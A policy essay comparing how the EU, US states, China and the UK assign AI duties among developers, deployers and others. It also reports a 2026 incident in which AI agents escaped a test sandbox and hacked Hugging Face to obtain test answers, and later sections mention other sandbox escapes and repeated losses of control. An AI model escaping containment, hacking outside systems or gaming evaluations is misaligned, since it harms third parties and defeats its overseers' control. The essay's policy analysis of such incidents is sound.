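Legislators could add the role of "orchestrator" for whoever chooses an agent's components and decides how they work together. This would give authorities one party to ask about the combined system. The role works best where a single firm assembles everything, but that firm is usually the provider already. In the example, V wrote the orchestration program, C chose the tools, and the model determined when they were used. V and C could each claim that the other was the orchestrator. If agents from different firms found each other at run time, there might be no orchestrator.

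Duties tied to permissions look more promising. Whoever can give an agent access to data, tools or actions would have to set sensible limits, keep records and be able to withdraw access. *Regulating AI Agents* recommends paying more attention to tools and permissions, though it doesn't work out a detailed rule. V would have to build the controls, and C would have to decide whether an office agent needs to read job applications. An inspector could check both from the system's settings and logs. Nannini and colleagues stress that providers should enforce such limits outside the model, so that they hold even when the model makes a bad choice.

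But permissions are only partial evidence of an agent's purpose. C's agent might need the applications folder to schedule interviews, and the same access would let it rank the applicants. A small employer might also accept V's default settings without understanding them. And even if the agent's access is limited, someone would still have to test whether A's model ranks older applicants fairly.

Nugteren would divide responsibility, including for that testing, according to what each party can see. Model providers would document how their models are known to behave with other agents and say where they had not tested this. System providers and deployers would have the main responsibility for testing agents in the setting where they work. Agents would carry verifiable identifiers so that investigators could tell which ones took part. The AI Office would develop procedures for joint investigations.

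Each party may assume another has done the work, especially if they have no contract with each other. A law could reduce this risk by naming one party that must answer first to the authorities and the person affected. For the job ranking, that should be C, because C chose to use the agent for hiring and is the only company D knows. C should then be able to demand evidence from V and A, and recover money from them if their part of the system was at fault. V should also have to offer a setting that blocks hiring tasks, because C can't reasonably be expected to supervise every sentence its staff type.

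## Why do jurisdictions place the main duties on different parties?

Two explanations fit the cases best. The harm that lawmakers had in mind usually explains why a jurisdiction regulates developers in one law and users in another. Existing laws help explain why two jurisdictions treat the same harm differently. Limits on legal power, industry pressure and the cost of supervision also matter, but each fails to explain some important cases. Lawmakers have stated some of their reasons publicly, but the others are less certain because observers have to infer them from what lawmakers did and who lobbied them.

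### Existing laws as templates

The EU built most of the AI Act on its product-safety law. Under that law, a toy manufacturer must show that a toy is safe before selling it, and importers and distributors check the paperwork. The AI Act puts the provider in the manufacturer's place. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) argues that this treats AI systems as products rather than as bureaucratic processes. If the EU had treated hiring software as part of an employer's procedure for choosing staff, it would probably have given employer C more duties and toolmaker B fewer.

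Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires* (2023) offers a different account, describing the EU's approach to technology as driven by rights, China's by the state and America's by the market. The European Commission's explanation of its AI Act proposal partly supports this. *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (EU Monitor, 2021) stresses fundamental rights but also mentions preserving the EU's technological leadership.

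Concern for rights does not explain why the provider has the most duties. Providers must reduce risks until what remains is acceptable, as in product-safety law, while only a few deployers must assess effects on fundamental rights (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Applicant D will be able to ask for an explanation, but Kaminski and Selbst find no individual right of redress in the Act. Almada and Petit (2025) call the Act a hybrid of product safety and rights protection, which seems fair. The product-safety template can't explain A's duties, however, because the later rules on general-purpose models depart from it (Kaminski and Selbst).

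China built its AI rules on its existing control of online information. The Cyberspace Administration already supervised websites and apps, and it made whoever runs an AI service responsible for what the service produces. Zou and Zhang find that all of China's main AI rules address harmful content.

Older law explains less in the United States. Consumer-protection law usually regulates the business that deals with the consumer, as Utah's AI law does, but Colorado also regulates the developer. California's SB 53 seems to have drawn on companies' voluntary safety frameworks instead. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalise what the company and many of its competitors already did, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Developers had written those frameworks, so a law that made frameworks compulsory naturally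 applied to developers.

### Limits on legal power

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise rules for its internal market (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). A second basis, on data protection, supports narrower rules such as those on live facial recognition by police. The market basis helps explain why so many duties begin when a company places a product on the market. But it also supports duties on deployers and model developers, so it did not force the EU to place the main duties on any one party.

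Congress can override US states' laws, and the Constitution bars states from unduly burdening trade between them. These limits may explain why New York's act covers only models with some link to the state. But they don't explain why California's SB 53 regulates developers while Colorado regulates both developers and deployers, since both states face the same limits.

The UK Parliament can place duties on any party, so limits on its power do not explain why the UK relies on existing regulators or why its frontier AI bill has been delayed.

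### Which harm did lawmakers have in mind?

Comparing two laws from the same place helps explain why duties fall on different parties, because the legal powers and local industry stay much the same. California's SB 53 addresses catastrophes and regulates developers. The state's rules on automated decisions address how businesses treat individuals and regulate the business that uses the tool. The EU's AI Act has a similar division. Its duties on systemic risk fall on the model's developer, while its duties on hiring tools fall on the toolmaker and the employer.

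Placing the main duties on the developer makes sense for some risks, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whichever company builds an app on it. Whether a job applicant gets a fair hearing depends much more on the vendor's hiring tool and the employer's recruiters than on the underlying model.

But the harm alone doesn't determine who has the main duties. The table shows who has them when the concern is unfair treatment of applicants like D.

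| Law | Who owes the main duties | Template |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Toolmaker B | Product safety |
| UK law | Employer C | Equality and data protection |
| California's automated-decision rules | Employer C | Privacy |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | B and C | Consumer protection, in part |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (ministry's reading) | Toolmaker B | None obvious |

AI rules that build on product-safety law tend to place the main duties on the maker, while those that build on laws about how organisations treat people tend to place them on the employer. Colorado and South Korea fit this pattern less well.

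### How the EU came to regulate general-purpose models

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated uses of AI and did not properly address models that companies could adapt for thousands of uses. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) writes that the campaign group Future of Life Institute and others pointed this out in August 2021. Uuk worked on these provisions for the institute.

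In May 2022, France proposed regulating general-purpose AI models however people used them. France was then chairing the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, and by the end of the year those governments had agreed to some duties for providers of general-purpose systems. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to regulate all foundation models, another name for general-purpose models.

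By then, Europe had prominent developers of its own, including Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* reports that Cédric O, a former French digital minister, part-owned and advised Mistral. In June 2023 he helped organise a letter in which more than 150 executives warned that Parliament's text would leave the EU behind the United States. That October he said the Act could "kill" Mistral.

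The Commission suggested a compromise, with light duties for most models and stricter ones for the most capable. Talks broke down on 10 November, when France, Germany and Italy rejected tighter regulation of foundation models, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023).

On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper arguing that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself. Under their proposal, developers would publish technical information about their models and follow a code of conduct. Authorities could penalise them only after repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The next day, the Commission offered a weaker compromise that would make the extra rules for the most powerful models a non-binding code.

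Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said Parliament could not accept the three governments' proposal. He argued that even self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other firms (Meyer, 2023, *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*).

The deal negotiators reached on 8 December gave the EU AI Act two sets of binding duties for model developers, with lighter treatment for openly licensed models. President Macron had publicly lobbied for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024).

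France and Germany stated an industrial motive. The German economy minister, Robert Habeck, said Europe would gain little from having the best regulation but no European companies. The French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, praised Mistral and wanted the Act to regulate uses rather than models. Meyer infers that the two governments were protecting their own developers, and the evidence for this is strong. This explanation fits Italy less well, since neither TIME nor Meyer names an Italian developer that stood to gain.

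The governments of the EU's three largest economies tried to keep binding duties off model developers and failed. Industry pressure explains their position better than it explains the result. Their opponents argued that some harms, such as privacy violations during the collection of training data, happen before anyone builds an application. Concern about those harms, which ChatGPT made more urgent, seems to better explain why developers ended up with duties. Lobbying probably helps explain the lighter treatment of open models.

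Similar arguments returned in 2026. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported that Germany backed a push to let makers of machinery and medical devices follow their sectors' laws instead of the AI Act. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes two views of that year's changes to the Act. Critics think the EU gave in to large technology companies, while others think it was trying to protect people without driving developers away. Either motive would lead to a lighter law, so the changes alone can't show which view is right.

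### California's path from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first frontier bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to put safeguards in place, including a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have required outside audits and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused deaths or serious damage, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

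California's state Assembly passed SB 1047 by 41 votes to 9 in August 2024, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and said that rules should follow evidence about what AI systems can do. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that it might have to act alone if Congress did not.

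Newsom then convened a working group led by three experts, which published its report in June 2025. The group emphasised transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used the report as the basis for SB 53. The Assembly committee's analysis explains that legislators then narrowed the new bill to address opponents' concerns. Among other changes, they:

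- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The new law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations instead of focusing on risky uses, which suggests that his objection to selecting models by size was not decisive. It also reserved most duties for companies with high revenue, although business groups pointed out that the working group had advised against thresholds based on a developer's size. The biggest change was that the law demanded less of developers. Newsom's wish for better evidence may explain part of that change, since the working group supplied some, but the committee's analysis leaves little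 doubt that opposition also weakened the bill.

The location of the industry can't by itself explain both Newsom's veto and his signing of SB 53. His veto message said California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) cited the same figure to celebrate the new law. Having so many developers gives a state a reason to avoid driving them away, but also makes its rules for them more important.

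In California and the EU, industry pressure seems to have affected how demanding the duties were more than which party owed them. Colorado's repeal of its first AI Act also fits this pattern, because the replacement removed duties but kept both the developer and deployer roles. Cloud hosts are an exception, because California's SB 53 dropped all their duties.

### Industrial policy in China and the UK

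China's rules are harder to explain because less of the debate over them is public. Zou and Zhang cite Matt Sheehan's finding that companies, academics and journalists influence China's AI rules through public advocacy, technical advice and bargaining between government bodies. Companies may therefore have helped persuade regulators to exempt in-house use from the 2023 rules on generative AI.

But the government also wanted a stronger AI industry. The rules name both development and security as goals, and the legal scholar Wang Liming has argued that falling behind technologically is China's greatest danger. No public document comparable to the California committee's analysis seems to explain each change to the draft. Regulators may have given way to companies or wanted the same changes themselves.

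UK ministers have given two reasons for their approach at different times. In November 2023 the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, said the government would not regulate AI in the short term because new rules could harm innovation, according to TIME. More recently, ministers have emphasised that existing regulators understand their own sectors. Both reasons favour the same policy, so it is hard to tell which matters more.

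### Who can prevent harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally make the party that can avoid an accident most cheaply bear its cost. That party then has a reason to take precautions. The same argument can apply to duties imposed in advance, but legislators then have to work out who that party is and what it should do.

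Suppose 500 employers use hiring tools built on A's model, and the model wrongly treats gaps in employment as a sign of poor work. If nobody acts, the error will cause $15 million of harm. A can prevent the harm by fixing the model for $2 million, or the employers can prevent it by checking their own rankings for $20,000 each.

A's fix: $2 million

Employers' checks: 500 × $20,000 = $10 million

The duty should fall on A, and including the cost of supervision strengthens the case. If inspecting A costs the state $200,000 and inspecting each employer costs $5,000, the total is $2.2 million if A has the duty and $12.5 million if the employers do. Placing the duty on employers would be cheaper only if fewer than 88 of them used the model.

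Now suppose the model favours applicants who have a driving licence. This preference is useful to 480 employers hiring drivers, but unfair at 20 hiring office staff, where it will cause $6 million of harm. A doesn't know which jobs its model is being used for, so it can only remove the preference for everyone, which would cost each of the 480 employers $10,000 in extra sorting. Each employer knows what its job involves and can check whether the preference suits it for $500.

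A's fix: 480 × $10,000 = $4.8 million

Employers' checks: 500 × $500 = $250,000

The duty should now fall on the employers. Even if the state inspected all 500 of them, the total would be only $2.75 million.

Teichmann uses similar reasoning to explain the AI Act, arguing that manufacturers have the main duties in product-safety law because they control the design, and that deployers must oversee AI systems because only they can step in during use. The Act broadly matches this reasoning, but that doesn't prove that lawmakers followed it. In 2023, both the three governments and Parliament could have used Calabresi's argument, and each was right about some harms. The governments thought the risks arose in applications, while Parliament wanted to catch problems such as language bias in the model, before they could spread to every product.

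The number of firms to supervise doesn't reliably predict lawmakers' choices either. In their draft report *China's AI Policies*, Jernite, Chen and colleagues counted 15 Chinese organisations that had published original models with at least 250 billion weights on Hugging Face since the start of 2025. The count leaves out models whose weights are not public, but China probably has far fewer developers of large models than the 1,245 services on the government's register. If China had mainly wanted fewer firms to supervise, it would have regulated the developers. Its concern with what the public sees explains its choice better.

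The UK also relies on supervising many users, but it already funds the regulators that do this. South Korea's ministry treats business users as outside the Act partly to avoid burdening every industry, which is closer to an argument about cost.

The US frontier laws fit the supervision argument best, because few companies train models large enough to be covered. New York charges large developers part of the cost of running its scheme. But California's legislators gave catastrophic risk as their reason for regulating developers, and the idea that they also wanted to save on supervision is only an inference.

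## What do these choices mean for the risks of the most capable models?

The EU requires the most of a frontier developer before anything goes wrong. California, New York and Illinois also make developers plan ahead, but developers do not have to report most incidents until someone is badly hurt. China regulates public services closely but has mainly guidance for models the public never uses. The UK relies on developers to cooperate.

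### Five scenarios in four jurisdictions

Suppose developer A has more than $500 million in revenue, trained its model with over 10^26 operations and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Each cell of the table shows who has the main duty, whether that duty applies before harm occurs, and whom that party must tell. The US column shows the position from 2028, when all three state laws will be fully in force.

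| Scenario | EU | China | California, New York and Illinois | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer seeks dangerous help from a hosted model | Developer; before harm; AI Office, after a serious incident | Service provider; before harm; the authorities, on finding illegal use | Developer; before harm; the state, after death, injury or vast damage | No general AI duty |
| Thieves copy a model's weights before release | Developer; probably before harm; AI Office, within days | None in the generative AI rules; general cybersecurity law applies | Developer; before harm; the state, only if the theft leads to death or injury | No AI duty; general security and data law applies |
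| A model used inside the lab escapes its developer's control | Developer; probably before harm; AI Office, after a serious incident | Guidelines only | Developer; before harm; the state, only after death, injury or certain kinds of deception | None |
| An outsider removes the safeguards of a downloadable model | Original developer; before release; AI Office, after a serious incident | Whoever offers the altered model to the public; before harm; the authorities, through filing | Original developer; before release; the state, after death, injury or vast damage | No AI duty; criminal law covers some misuse |
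| A developer sells a very capable model only to businesses | Developer; before harm; AI Office | Unclear | Developer; before harm; the public, through a transparency report | Business customers, under their own sector's rules |

China has the strictest rules of the four on reporting misuse of a hosted model. Under the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers a customer using its service for illegal activity must act against the customer and tell the authorities, even if nobody has been harmed. The EU and the US states require safeguards in advance, but they do not require A to report a blocked request for help with a weapon.

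The US rules are weakest on theft of model weights. A large developer must explain in its framework how it secures unreleased weights, as the National Law Review notes. But if thieves copy the weights and nobody has yet been hurt, A need not tell any of the three states. Once someone has used the stolen copy to cause a death, a warning comes too late, and A might never learn that the copy was involved. In the EU, a signatory of the Code has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

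Selling only to businesses makes little difference in the EU or the US states, because both count it as supplying the model. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, A must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will reach the systemic-risk threshold. In China, A's status depends on how broadly regulators interpret "the public". A model sold only to businesses that could find flaws in banking software might therefore be checked less there than a public chatbot that writes poems.

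### What happened when a model did escape

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models, including an unreleased one, could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to a sandbox, a test environment without internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how agents running on these models exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

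Arnold and Llerena think the three state laws arguably required no report. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm, and the fourth, deception by a model, doesn't count if a test was designed to provoke it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena are less sure, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a sandbox and did not plan for an attack on a real company. But they doubt the incident showed enough added risk of catastrophe to be reportable. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the escape fell below its reporting threshold.

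On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI under older laws, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab faces. If the state wins, general law will have filled part of the gap, but only after the harm occurred. The state had to subpoena OpenAI for information, and says it received mostly public material and redacted documents.

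In the EU, the Code's five-day deadline would probably apply to an attack like this one, if the AI Act covers internal use. But a deadline is of little use if the developer doesn't notice that its model has escaped, so monitoring matters at least as much as reporting.

Arnold and Llerena would make developers report thefts and losses of control even when nobody is hurt, with a short notice first and the details later. That seems right, because a short notice takes a large company little effort and the states already accept that some of what they receive must stay confidential. OpenAI itself now wants California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

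### Does China's focus on public services miss frontier risk?

China's rules can address the risks of the most capable models, although the table may suggest otherwise. China's large developers also run public chatbots, so they are service providers and must file before launch. Filing gives regulators a chance to hold back a public release, which none of the three US states can do. How well this addresses the risks depends largely on what the regulators check.

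Zhang, Kodama and colleagues explain that China's Interim Measures require a provider to show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects people's rights, and is reasonably transparent and reliable. A recommended national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these aims into specific tests. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and the reliability of the service. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and do less to prevent catastrophes.

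If A's model refuses every banned political question but can plan an attack on a power grid, it might still do well on most of these tests. Filing also comes too late for a model that escapes during development, and A doesn't have to file a new model that it uses only in-house. So the simple reading is wrong about who is covered but largely right about what regulators look for. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* similarly finds that Chinese regulators still focus on information security and content, and that the leading labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance.

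China could change the tests without changing who must take them. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues recommend adding evaluations of catastrophic risk and requiring frontier developers to maintain safety policies like those in California. They see the standard's numerical thresholds as a sign that regulators are willing to set measurable safety requirements.

Chinese authorities can also act quickly without a new law. After OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of concerns about data security.

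### China's safety frameworks

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, covers much of what the filing tests leave out. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published it with the national computer emergency response team. The framework discusses the spread of nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, the misuse of open models, and the loss of human control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the framework describes a sudden leap in intelligence, after which an AI system acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power.

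The framework also grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used (SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). A very capable model could therefore rank high even if it had only a few business customers. But the framework is guidance, so A would not break the law by ignoring it.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, is closer to the five scenarios. It mentions stolen weights, and warns that people can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also describes models that broke out of test environments and hacked real systems to improve their scores, behaviour that closely resembles the Hugging Face attack. The framework calls for clear responsibilities for developers, service providers and users,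 and has separate guidelines for building a model, building an application, running it and using it. If lawmakers made these guidelines binding, China would have a developer role much like the EU's.

In guidelines on AI agents issued in May 2026, China's internet regulator and other authorities asked developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They also identified "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under Chinese standards, developers may commission outside safety assessments but don't have to.

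### What the Chinese labs have promised

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, promising to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. An updated version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". Five more companies signed it, but DeepSeek was absent from the second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

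The labs have published little evidence that they keep these promises. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking but has not released the findings. Three Chinese companies also promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so. Western companies have a mixed record too. Eight of the summit's 20 signatories had missed the same commitment, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

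A binding law doesn't necessarily prevent such retreats. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its published framework if it discloses the change and its reasons.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, have written a more demanding framework for others to follow. It sets "yellow lines" that trigger extra protection and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release. A model crosses one red line if it makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread. No regulator enforces these lines, but in drawing them, Chinese experts have already done some of the technical work that a binding rule would need.

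### Can a law give duties to too few parties, or too many?

Rules that bind only developers don't cover some dangerous choices that others make. Suppose a water company gives developer A's model control of its pumps and lets it change the pressure without approval. A may have tested the model thoroughly and still not know about the pumps. The US frontier laws require nothing of the water company. From December 2027, the AI Act will require a deployer to supervise a high-risk system like this one, and the UK already has regulators for water and energy. This gap in developer-only rules is a good reason to keep sector rules even where a frontier law is strong.

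Duties on everyone can fail in a different way, because each party may rely on the others. Suppose A, working alone, would find 90% of the dangerous faults in its model. If B and C each caught half of the faults that reached them, the share that nobody caught would fall from 10% to:

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 2.5%

But if each party did less because it expected the others to do the work, A might find only 60% of the faults, and B and C only 20% each of what reached them:

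0.40 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 26%

The figures are invented, but they show that giving duties to more parties can make people less safe. Extra checks help if each party has its own task and can't excuse itself by blaming another. For the most capable models, the developer should have to test for dangerous abilities, protect the weights and report escapes, because nobody else can do these things well. Whoever connects the model to pumps or bank accounts should have to limit what it can do there.

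Someone in government must also be able to understand the reports. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both the United States and China, the bodies with authority over frontier AI lack the specialised capacity to evaluate it, and the bodies that know most about testing often lack authority. A duty to report dangers to an office that can't assess them protects people less than the table suggests.

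### Do strict rules in one place protect people elsewhere?

One jurisdiction's rules can affect model behavior elsewhere, because developers usually sell the same model worldwide. If EU law leads developer A to train its model to refuse requests for help with weapons, customers in Brazil and Japan get the same refusals. Slaughter and May point out that running a different model for each region is often too expensive, which may help explain why Anthropic added its text watermark everywhere. Measures outside the model are easier to limit to one region. For example, A could monitor European customers for misuse more closely than customers elsewhere.

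According to Slaughter and May, there is mixed evidence for a wider "Brussels effect", in which EU rules shape laws and companies' behaviour abroad. South Korea and Brazil have borrowed parts of the AI Act, while the US federal government, the UK and China have taken a lighter approach. Strict rules might also lead developers to delay or withhold products in Europe, but an escaped AI agent could still attack computers there.

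OpenAI's agents have already caused problems abroad. The California complaint lists a German website among the places they reached. Australia's prime minister said in September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal on 18 June (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face*). The government said the agent had accessed no personal information. None of the US frontier laws would have required OpenAI to warn Australia, because the reports they require go to state officials.

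Sharing reports between governments would help. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with countries that have agreements to protect it. Some US state laws, by contrast, limit what officials can pass on about a developer's internal use of its models. Arnold and Llerena argue that the federal government needs this information most, because it leads on national security.

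Voluntary testing can protect people abroad too. When the UK's AI Security Institute finds a weakness and the developer fixes it, customers everywhere benefit, although no British law required the test. The United States has also set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government early access to some frontier models. Slaughter and May think such outside testing could have more force than the AI Act, which mostly leaves testing to providers. But other countries that benefit have no say in what the testers look for.

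Downloadable models are the hardest for any single jurisdiction to regulate. At least seven Chinese developers release highly capable models with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026). Lawfare reports that a joint US and UK evaluation found one of them, Kimi K3, to be about as capable as American frontier models from roughly six months earlier. In August, Kimi K3 got around a British test sandbox. SB 53 would do little to control Kimi K3 if its developer never did business in California, even though anyone there could download the model.

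The AI Act applies if the developer makes an open-weight model available in the EU, but it can do little about copies that people have already downloaded and altered. The country where the developer works has the best chance to prevent harm because it can require tests before release. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* says China may introduce different levels of control for these models.

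Governments may also restrict exports mainly to protect their own advantage. In June 2026, the United States blocked foreigners from using some of Anthropic's most capable models. A month later, Chinese officials were discussing export limits and penalties for stealing or leaking model technology, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). China had new AI export controls by late October, though they would probably not end open releases, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Such controls might slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but they can also keep foreign testers from the models they most need to examine.
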